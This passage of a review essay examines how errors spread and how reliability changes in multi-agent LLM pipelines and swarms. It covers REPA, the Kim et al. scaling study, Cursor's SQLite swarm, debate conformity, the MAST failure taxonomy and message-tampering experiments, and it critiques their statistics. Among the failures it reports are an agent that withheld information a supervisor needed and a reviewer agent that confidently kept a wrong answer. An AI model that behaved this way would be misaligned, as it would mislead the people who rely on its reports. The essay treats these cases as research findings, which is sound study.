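In the contract pipeline, only the reader saw the scan. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm it does when later stages can't see the original input. Their pipeline solves arithmetic word problems in four stages, which extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute the answer and format it. Each stage normally sees only the output of the one before. The researchers planted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, then varied how many of the later stages could also see the original problem.

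The results for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, were:

| Later stages that can see the problem | Solved without the fault | Solved with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% |
| The second stage only | 70% | 53% |
| All three | 87% | 60% |

Showing the problem to the second stage accounted for most of the recovery and added about 60 tokens per problem. To check whether the longer prompt alone explained the benefit, the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, and the benefit disappeared. Two of the other three models gave similar results. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the fault did no detectable harm, but that pipeline solved only 20% of the problems to begin with.

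Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, a component that reviews the work and can change it. On the two Qwen models, an inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers. When it could see the problem, accuracy was about 60 points higher. They call this comparison exploratory, but it fits the example of the contract reviewer, which approved a wrong price because the price matched the extracted terms.

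The planted fault was crude, and these problems were short enough for any stage to solve from scratch. In a research system, the early stages may have read two hundred pages to answer a one-sentence question, so a later stage could not rebuild their work from the question alone.

Components often fail to use the evidence they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, so most of the later steps could build on it. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample left out runs that succeeded because an agent noticed and fixed an error, so these figures don't show how often correction works. A Claude model annotated the runs, and it reported high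 confidence for fewer than half of the records.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

If agents differ in how much of an error they pass on, one could measure each agent separately and calculate how errors will spread through a whole system. Yu and colleagues propose a method for this called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The measurement starts with pairs of runs that have the same question, model and workflow. In one run of each pair, a language model has edited the input to contain an error, such as a wrong date. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs at every agent and scores from 0 to 1 how much the agent's input and output each changed on four kinds of error: factual mistakes, unsupported statements, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. The unedited run need not be correct, since the scores measure only the difference between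 the two.

From many such pairs, the method estimates two tables of numbers (matrices) for each agent v. The first, A_v, describes how changes in the source and in other agents' messages combine into a change in the agent's input. The second, M_v, describes how a change in the input becomes a change in the output:

x_in = A_v f_v and x_out = M_v x_in

Here f_v lists the changes that reach the agent. The estimates come from a form of linear regression that allows no negative values.

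The last step links the agents along the workflow. The predicted output change of one agent becomes part of the input change of the next, so for three agents in a line and an initial change z, the final change is M₃A₃M₂A₂M₁A₁z. Suppose there is only one kind of error and the initial change has size 0.4. If the first agent passes on half of it, the second enlarges what it receives by 50% and the third passes on 80%, the final change is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the error can reach the last agent by several routes, the method adds their contributions. It handles feedback loops by treating each call to an agent as a separate agent. Unlike pⁿ, this product can grow as well as shrink, because it measures the size of an error, not just whether one occurred.

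The researchers then tested their predictions on questions they had not used for fitting. They measured a system's susceptibility as the size of the change in its final output relative to the size of the injected error. The rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84 across the three models, where 1 would mean that the method ranked every experimental condition correctly. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without using the workflow, averaged 0.47.

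The method is much less impressive at predicting amounts. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. A builder could use it to decide which of two designs is more fragile, but not to predict how fragile either one is.

REPA can also help researchers choose which agent to repair. In one experiment, researchers disabled one or two agents by making them return a placeholder, then compared several methods of choosing one agent whose instructions would be restored. Accuracy was about 0.17 with the agents disabled, 0.31 after restoring the agent REPA chose, and 0.32 in the undamaged systems. In another experiment, researchers gave retrieved documents only to the agent REPA selected. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

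The repair result is nearly perfect, but the conditions were favourable. An agent that returns a placeholder is much easier to spot than one that returns a plausible wrong number. The method also compared each damaged run with a healthy run on the same question. A company that had the healthy run would already have its answer and would not need the repair.

The predictions have limits. All three models belong to the Qwen family. The observer that scored the runs for the prediction test was not fully blind, because its material included a label describing the injected error, though it was instructed not to treat the label as evidence. Accuracy also varied by subject, with rank correlations ranging from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. The scores measure changes in content, so nobody can convert them into the probability that a system fails, which a company would need to use the product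 rule.

### A study in which errors shrank

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors that models make without any prompting. The researchers ran 500 chains on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, half with two agents and half with three. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. Software split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or has no support. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and the opinion of a language-model judge.

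| Chain | Hallucination score, first → last agent | Factual accuracy, first → last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 → 0.345 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 → 0.272 | 0.789 → 0.769 |

Errors shrank as measured by the hallucination score, and they shrank more in the longer chains. The product rule would imply the opposite. But factual accuracy also fell slightly.

The claim-by-claim results help explain how both can happen. As claims passed from one agent to the next, the agents corrected 35.2% of those tracked and made 19.4% less wrong. They left errors unchanged in 21.3% of cases and made them worse in 7.3%. They deleted 11.4% of claims outright, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or removed something that had been right. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less, and some of the improvement seems to have come from this.

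A bigger problem is that the chains appear to have used the three models in a fixed order, with GPT-5.3 always first and LLaMA-3-70B always third. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score over the whole experiment is 0.417564, exactly the average for first agents. LLaMA's average is 0.272413, exactly the score of the last agent in the three-agent chains. The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 could mean that agents correct each other, or simply that LLaMA scores lower on this measure than GPT-5.3.

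A smaller comparison of different orders suggests that the chain and the choice of last model both contributed to the improvement. When GPT-5.3 went last in a chain of three, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two models. Both scores are well below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped it. When LLaMA went last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271. By these figures, somewhat more than half of the reported improvement came from the chain and the rest from the choice of last model, but this split is rough because the paper doesn't report the number of runs for this comparison.

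Jamshidi and colleagues also describe plans to test chains of five and seven agents and to inject errors, but their detailed results cover only two and three agents. The results therefore don't show whether the improvement continues, levels off or reverses in longer chains, where the product rule predicts the lowest reliability.

Both this study and REPA use language models to score intermediate answers, and mistakes in that scoring can distort measurements of error cascades. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The automatic judge penalised agents for reporting a teammate's mistake, so an agent that warned the others about the wrong city could score as if it had repeated the error.

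## Does adding agents make a system more or less reliable?

Adding agents helps a lot on some tasks and hurts a lot on others. The largest controlled comparison is a scaling study by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, published in December 2025 and later extended. On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 80.8% more often than single agents. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, teams of independent agents succeeded 70.0% less often than single agents. The average change across all six benchmarks and four multi-agent designs was −0.3%.

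### What the scaling study compared

The researchers ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one topology and one benchmark. They tested a single agent and the four multi-agent topologies described earlier, using 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams usually had three workers, plus an orchestrator where the design required one. They kept the prompts, tools and reasoning budget the same throughout. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, and the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

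The teams and single agents may have been less closely matched on tokens than it sounds. The paper's figures for success per thousand tokens imply that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, perhaps because the budget covers reasoning but not messages. If the teams did use more tokens, they had an advantage, which makes their poor results more striking.

These are the average success rates across models:

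| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an analyst's questions about companies | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Handle e-mail, calendars and customer records | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
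| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The headline percentages are relative changes. The absolute changes are a gain of 28 percentage points in finance and a loss of 40 on PlanCraft. Independent agents did worst on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where their lead over a single agent is too small to be meaningful. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on Terminal-Bench and 20 on SWE-bench Verified, so any one model's score on either benchmark could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

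### Why financial analysis gained and planning lost

Kim and colleagues use execution traces to explain both outcomes. In the finance example, one worker studied regulation and news, a second read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effects on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. No worker needed another's result to start, and the orchestrator could compare three sets of evidence that a single agent would have had to collect one after another.

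In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting was worth assigning, since looking up a recipe takes one call and every agent can see the inventory. The team used its budget to coordinate three steps that one agent could carry out alone.

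This trace explains why centralised teams lost half their success rate, but not the 70% loss among independent agents, which send each other no messages. They probably did worse because each had only a share of the budget, and because three plans that each rely on having the whole inventory don't combine into one valid plan.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, puts the cost of handoffs into a formula. If a task has k steps and passes between agents h times, it costs

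k × c_step + h × (c_message + c_reconstruction)

where the last term is the effort the receiver spends working out what the message left out. Suppose that fixing a software fault takes three steps of 100 tokens each. One agent needs 300 tokens. Three specialists need two handoffs, and if each costs 25 tokens for the message and 20 for reconstruction, the total is 390. The specialists must contribute something the single agent lacked, or the extra 90 tokens buy nothing.

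A team can finish faster when the work is separable. One agent takes 24 minutes to do three eight-minute reviews of a supplier, covering law, security and cost. Three agents working at once take eight minutes, plus perhaps two to assign the work and combine the results, so they finish 2.4 times as fast. Banu invented the numbers for both examples, and they concern cost and speed, not correctness. Under a fixed budget, however, handoffs leave fewer tokens for the task.

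It is hard to tell in advance which kind of task one has. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, and the two extreme cases scored almost the same, with 0.407 for Finance Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft. They conclude that separability matters more than complexity. This seems right, but the score could not have shown it, because one of its three components is how much teams had been seen to hurt performance on that benchmark. The study has no measure of separability that could be applied to a new task before trying a team on it.

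### The figures of 17.2 and 4.4

The study is best known for the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. An earlier version of the paper defined error amplification as a ratio of failure rates, which encouraged readers to think that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

The revised paper separates two measures. Task-level error amplification is the share of tasks a team fails, divided by the share a single agent fails. Trace-level error amplification is an estimate, from execution traces, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The famous figures are trace-level. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the paper imply slightly less:

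| Topology | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates here, because single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks. Even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only about 1.9 times as high (1/0.534).

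When single agents rarely fail, that ceiling is much higher, but Banu proves another one. Suppose n agents each do one subtask, each fails with probability p, and the whole job fails if any subtask does. If their errors are independent, the chain formula gives a failure probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than the sum of the separate chances, np. Dividing by p gives

amplification ≤ n

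The independent teams in the study had three agents each, and could therefore multiply the failure rate by at most three. Multiplying it by 17.2 would take at least 18 agents.

If a checker catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software update and err 10% of the time. Without a checker, the update fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. With a reviewer that catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, an amplification of 1.43.

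Even 2.71 overstates the harm of dividing the work, because it compares three agents doing three subtasks with one agent doing one. A single agent doing all three subtasks, with the same error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so dividing the work would not have increased the failure rate.

Banu cites 17.2 and 4.4 as consistent with the theorem but warns against treating them as values of its terms. They measure something else, so they only weakly support even the ranking. In the paper's results on factual errors, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams made 22.7% fewer than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The orchestrator helped most with omissions, where an agent forgets something already established. Omissions affected 15.8% to 25.2% of single-agent work and 8.3% of centralised work. A centralised team can therefore have a trace-level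 amplification of 4.4 and still make fewer mistakes than one agent.

It is also odd that independent agents have the highest trace-level figure. The paper's count of error types includes no coordination failures for them, since they never coordinate.

The study used a regression to predict each configuration's success from its properties. Trace-level error amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658), and neither was its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single-agent score was significant (p = 0.022), but I would put little weight on that result. Each topology has a single amplification value, applied to all six benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between topologies.

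### A rule about when to stop adding agents

Kim and colleagues also offer the practical rule that adding agents helps little or does harm once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is because there is less left to gain, while the overhead stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model GPT-5 nano solved 1 in 20 tasks alone and 7 in 20 in a centralised team. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 in 20 alone and 10 in 20 in a team.

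The rule is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Four of the six benchmarks fit it, but Workbench and Terminal-Bench do not. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench even though single agents scored well above 45%, and on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored below 45%, teams gained almost nothing. Chance can also produce this pattern. A model that gets lucky on 20 tasks when working alone will tend to score lower in the team runs, whatever the topology, and an unlucky one will tend to score higher.

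The paper calls this saturation effect its most robust finding, but the result that passes its strictest test (p = 0.004) is a different and less surprising one, that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. The saturation effect is the interaction between the single-agent score and the number of agents. Its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarities among results on the same benchmark, and there are only six benchmarks.

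The regression has a mixed record as a forecasting tool. It picked the best topology for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. For three newer models searching the web (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), it predicted that the hybrid design would be best, but that design wasn't the best for any of them. The best teams of these newer models still outperformed single agents, scoring 48% to 50% compared with 34% to 45%.

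The paper also concludes that teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little room to reason, though this applies only when the budget is fixed. Hybrid teams took 44 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had roughly 13 million tokens for each of its 10,000 agents, so this limit has little relevance to it.

### Cursor's old and new swarms

Large swarms have problems of their own. In July 2026, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, compared two versions of its swarm on a single large program. The company's own account is Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published on 20 July, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). Cursor was testing its own product, and some runs used its own model, Composer 2.5.

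In both swarms, planner agents divide the goal into tasks and worker agents carry them out. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, January 2026) describes an earlier swarm in which a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. That swarm built a web browser, which Lin concedes fell far short of polished software.

In the new test, the agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents that this test suite existed. It tried four combinations of models and gave the old and new swarms the same models and the same amount of time.

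The old swarm's run with the model Grok 4.5 went badly, and Cursor paused it before the two-hour mark. By then its agents had saved 68,000 changes to the code, about 70 times the new swarm's pace, but much of this was agents getting in each other's way. They produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. One file had 7,771 conflicts among 1,173 agents. Planners who did not know of each other designed the same parts more than once, and the program ended up with 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. The new swarm settled on nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

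Cursor had made several changes:

| Problem in the old swarm | Change in the new one |
|---|---|
| Two planners design the same thing separately | Planners make the design decisions themselves and may not hand the same question to two branches |
| Two planners keep undoing each other's work | Agents record decisions in shared documents, the code links to them, and a separate agent reconciles contradictions |
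| Workers overwrite others' changes or abandon their own | A neutral agent resolves each conflict |
| Popular files grow until everyone collides in them | Workers flag the file, and an outside agent splits it up |
| Agents avoid changing core code even when it is wrong | An agent may break it deliberately and leave a written reason, which others find when their own code stops working |

After four hours, the new swarm had passed between 73% and 85% of the queries, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every new run eventually reached 100%. One old run, with Claude Fable 5 as planner, also reached 100%, but its engine took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm. Comparing only the final scores would miss most of the difference, including the extra code that someone would have to maintain.

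Cursor also tried several kinds of reviewers. Some saw everything the worker had done, some saw only its output, and some saw only the code as a whole. Others ran on different models. No kind of reviewer caught everything, but they caught different errors, so combining them helped. If two reviewers each catch half the errors and their misses are unrelated, a quarter of the errors get past both, compared with half if they miss the same ones. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, but doesn't report how many errors each reviewer caught.

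Because the models and the time were the same, the improvement must come from how Cursor organised the agents. Cursor introduced its changes together, so the test can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that a swarm beats a single agent, because all the formally graded runs used swarms.

*Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on a personal website, adds that this was one task in one field, with an unusually good test suite. The manual is unusually good too, since few companies have 835 pages on exactly what their software should do. A full score on the queries doesn't show that the database is fast or keeps its data through a power cut. Cursor looked for cheating but had not analysed the finished code in depth. It had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but switched to GPT-5.5 after the newer model fell into runaway spirals that Cursor had no time to fix. The claim that the new swarm succeeded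 in "every" configuration therefore covers only the four that Cursor reported.

Cursor and Kim et al. seem to disagree about where a strong model is most useful. Cursor got similar scores at very different prices, from $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 planning for Composer workers to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role, and concludes that mainly the planner needs to be strong. In the web searches in Kim et al.'s scaling study, strong workers under a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse for all three companies' models. But Cursor's cheap workers weren't especially weak, since Composer matches GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. They also had detailed instructions to follow, whereas a worker searching the web has to judge what it finds.

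### Single agents with the same tools and information

Many comparisons, including the one between Google's co-mathematician and its underlying model, give the team more resources than the single agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) discusses a proof by Ao and colleagues (2026) that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of teamwork. If two designs differ in their tools, their documents or the length of their transcripts, any gain could come from the extra information.

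They also cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Kim and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that teams helped less as the underlying models improved.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five ways of coordinating agents on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. All the questions were settled after the model's training data ended. Every design used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same prompts, the same limit on each answer and no web search, but total computing could vary. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest difference, so it does not show that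 the designs are equally good.

A reasonable objection to this kind of control is that teams are often useful because they gather more information, and copies of one model with no web search have little new information to exchange. A company choosing a system may not care whether a better answer comes from teamwork or from more reading, but it should care whether one agent could do the same reading for less. The best counterexample so far is the Microsoft and Berkeley result, in which teams beat well-resourced single agents on a handful of tasks.

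### When a correct minority gives way

Agents that debate can correct each other, but they can also talk each other out of the right answer. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Wynn and colleagues (2025) documented debates in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. Kim and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues (2023), who found that debate does not reliably beat self-consistency, which means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

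A small calculation shows why the pressure to agree matters. Three agents are each right with probability p, independently, and then debate until they agree. Suppose that one correct agent wins over two wrong ones with probability a, and that one wrong agent wins over two correct ones with probability b. The group is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(1 − b) + 3p(1 − p)²a

With a = b = 0, the majority always wins, so the debate gives the same result as a vote but takes more computation. The debate beats the vote only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p).

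Suppose that, among three agents, a correct minority persuades the majority 30% of the time (a = 0.3) and a wrong minority does so 5% of the time (b = 0.05). If each agent is right 60% of the time, voting gives the right answer 64.8% of the time and debate 71.3%. If each is right 90% of the time, voting gives 97.2% and debate 96.8%. Debate does worse in the second case because, with accurate agents, a correct minority that could win the others over is much rarer than a correct majority that could be misled. If a correct minority never persuades the majority (a = 0), debate cannot do better than a vote.

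In the scaling study, debating teams had the highest average success of any design, 47.7%, so conformity did not cancel out the benefits of debate. But they led single agents by only about one point and took more than three times as many turns. Kim and colleagues also found that contradictions between agents made up a median of 2.3% of the text in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. Agents probably agree more on easy tasks, so this doesn't show that agreement is a sign of a correct answer. A system that reports only the final consensus also hides any agent's earlier objection.

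### When more agents are worth adding

The company that services lifts could use extra agents in two quite different ways. If it has 400 contracts to renew, it can give each one to a separate agent. No renewal depends on another, so the work finishes sooner, and if an agent misreads a discount, the mistake affects only one offer.

Dividing a single contract among five components is harder to justify. The price depends on the terms and the terms depend on the scan, so the work is closer to PlanCraft than to financial analysis, and one agent with access to the scan could do everything except the final approval. Another agent is worth adding if it has something the first one lacks, such as a fresh look at the scan or a different model, but a reviewer that sees only the extracted terms has neither.

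The company can test this cheaply by giving a single agent the team's tools and budget and running it on old contracts whose correct prices the company knows. If the agent gets 95% of the prices right, a team can add at most five percentage points, and it first has to make up for any errors its handoffs introduce. If the agent gets 35% right and the work splits easily into independent parts, a team with an orchestrator that compares the results is worth trying.

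## What goes wrong inside these systems?

Most recorded failures are mundane. Components repeat work, continue after the task is finished or ignore part of their instructions, and the checks that should catch this are weak. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the list of failures that most later studies start from.

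### How the researchers built the list

Six experts read 150 execution traces from five multi-agent frameworks working on programming and mathematics. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Without a preset list of failures, the experts wrote down what went wrong and grouped their notes until further traces added nothing new. They identified 14 kinds of failure.

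Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it was measured on a few traces, with annotators who had just settled the definitions together.

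OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% is high partly because most failures are absent from most traces. The paper's other accuracy figures imply that always answering "absent" would have been right about 84% of the time. The model missed 23% of the failures people had marked, and about 17% of those it reported were not in the human labels.

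| Group | Failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Does not recognise that the task is done | 12.4% |
| | Ignores the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Oversteps its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
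| | Guesses instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks little or nothing | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares of the 14 kinds add up to 100%, so each is a share of all failures, not of all runs. They also changed between versions of the paper. The three groups now account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of failures, while *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 42%, 37% and 21%, apparently from an earlier version.

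### Examples from the traces

A planner in HyperAgent, a system for repairing software, had to fix a fault in a plotting library. It wrote the same analysis twice, word for word. The team never reproduced the fault, and the planner ended up waiting for a reply from the user.

In a mathematics system, one agent was asked how many gift bows someone could make from a ribbon, without being told any lengths. It correctly answered that the problem could not be solved. The other agent kept sending a standard message that asked for more work until an answer appeared, because the designers had provided no way to finish a problem that has no answer.

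ChatDev is a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. A user asked it for a word-guessing game that picks a new word each day and has no fixed word list, but the program it delivered had one.

Withheld information is rare in the annotators' count, at 0.85%. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app had the required username format but did not send it to the supervisor, and the supervisor did not request it. The logins kept failing until the task failed. In a very similar case, a HyperAgent component identified a fix for a fault but sent the planner only the relevant code, without the fix. The annotators labelled this as acting against its own reasoning, so the 0.85% may understate how often useful information fails to reach the component that needs it.

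Verification often covers only what is easy to check. A chess program from ChatDev compiled and passed review, but no component had tested it against the rules of chess. In a shopping problem, an agent read "20 fish" as $20 worth of fish and reported a total of $43. A second agent ran the calculation correctly on the wrong input and returned 43. The reviewer's check in the contract pipeline had a similar flaw.

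Even a careful review can fail. In one example, agents had to calculate how many more hours a painter needed to finish 12 rooms at seven hours each, with five already painted. The correct answer is 49, but one agent had answered 14. When it reviewed another agent's correct solution, it objected that the calculation should be "84 - 35 = 49, not 84 - (7 x 5) = 49", although the two calculations are the same. It rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and kept its answer of 14.

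### Design and model quality

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the systems' design and that better models alone will not remove them. Their strongest evidence is probably a comparison of two frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which each ran 100 programming tasks on the same models. MetaGPT passes work through a fixed sequence of steps, while in ChatDev pairs of agents talk until one of them declares the subtask finished.

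| Runs out of 100 with this failure | ChatDev, Qwen2.5-Coder | MetaGPT, Qwen2.5-Coder | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Does not recognise that the task is done | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Stops too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Checks little or nothing | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |

With Qwen, the assembly line nearly eliminated the failure to stop, but it stopped too early in 47 runs and skipped checks far more often than the other system. With CodeLlama, a much weaker model, the design made less difference because both systems failed in most of these ways.

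The researchers also tried to repair ChatDev. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended discussions before the chief executive agreed. The researchers rewrote the roles so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. With the same model, GPT-4o, success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

The paper describes this as a workflow change that raised success by 9.4%. The increase was 9.4 percentage points, from 8 tasks solved to 11. The researchers changed the workflow by rewriting the prompts, and they also told the tester to look for edge cases, which may have contributed to the gain. In a larger change, the work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, and this version solved 13 tasks. With only 32 tasks, chance could easily account for differences of this size.

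A second attempt at repair, tested on 200 mathematics problems repeated six times, gave firmer results. A clearer prompt with a section for checking the answer raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier instead raised it to 85.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant. With GPT-4o, each change raised the score by four to five percentage points.

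The repairs show that a builder can improve a system without a better model, though a change that helps one model may not help another. Even the best version of ChatDev failed 19 of the 32 tasks, and nobody tested how many a stronger model would have solved with the original design, so the repairs don't show that design matters more than model quality.

### How far the MAST figures reach

The paper reports that the frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They were open-source systems running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, on benchmark tasks such as writing a Sudoku program. The frameworks were not all tested on the same benchmark, so the rates can't be used to rank them. The rates also don't describe current products.

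Many recorded failures are also harmless. Repeated steps and poor checks appear in successful runs too. Cemri and colleagues call other failures "fatal" because they appear almost only in failed runs, but the percentages suggest that they compared about 30 runs per framework. If so, ChatDev failed to recognise a finished task in two of 20 failed runs and none of ten successful ones. Even if this failure were unrelated to the outcome, both cases would fall in failed runs 44% of the time.

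*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compared 27 papers on agent failures and found that MAST's three groups overlap with its own categories. The overlap is weak confirmation, since MAST's list was one of the sources for those categories.

### Lost and damaged messages

MAST records failures that arose during ordinary runs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caused failures deliberately by tampering with the messages between agents. They ran 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. In each faulty run, they made a message disappear, arrive late or out of date, lose part of its content, or change its meaning. The study covers more than 29,000 runs. In the main analysis, the fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

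The 80.2% can include runs that gave a correct answer, because some tasks count as solved only if the supporting evidence also arrives intact. In one failed run, the answer was correct but three required pieces of evidence were missing. The researchers planted every fault, so the 80.2% doesn't measure how often messages go wrong in practice.

The most worrying failures were the silent ones, in which the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. They made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records. None of the failures were silent when the final evidence never arrived, which left a component waiting for it. When a message arrived readable but incomplete, the component still had something to work with, and 76.2% of the failures were silent.

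A lost message did less harm when a component could check again. In 110 matched runs on website administration, the worker lost an observation partway through. Of the 82 runs in which it later received another table of data, 74 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

The researchers also compared three layouts. In the sequential layout, the worker's evidence passes through a verifier to a component that makes the final decision. In the hierarchical layout, it goes to a supervisor. In what they call the flat layout, a second copy of the evidence goes straight from the worker to the final decision. Under faults, the sequential layout succeeded 3.3% of the time, the hierarchical layout 3.2%, and the flat layout 53.0%. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

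The test favoured the flat layout, so it does not show decisively that design matters more than model quality. The researchers damaged one path and left the other copy untouched. When they damaged every path in a smaller test, the flat layout failed all 18 runs. A second copy is useful only if the same fault does not reach it, and voting depends on the same condition. The extra path also barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one.

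### Debates that do not recover

Agents can also make poor use of messages that reach them intact. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 debates on questions from fields such as medicine, finance and programming. Of these, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers used language models to sort the errors into categories in the 3,211 failed debates that had lasted more than one round. As a check, people who had not seen the categories described the errors in 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they found fitted one of the categories.

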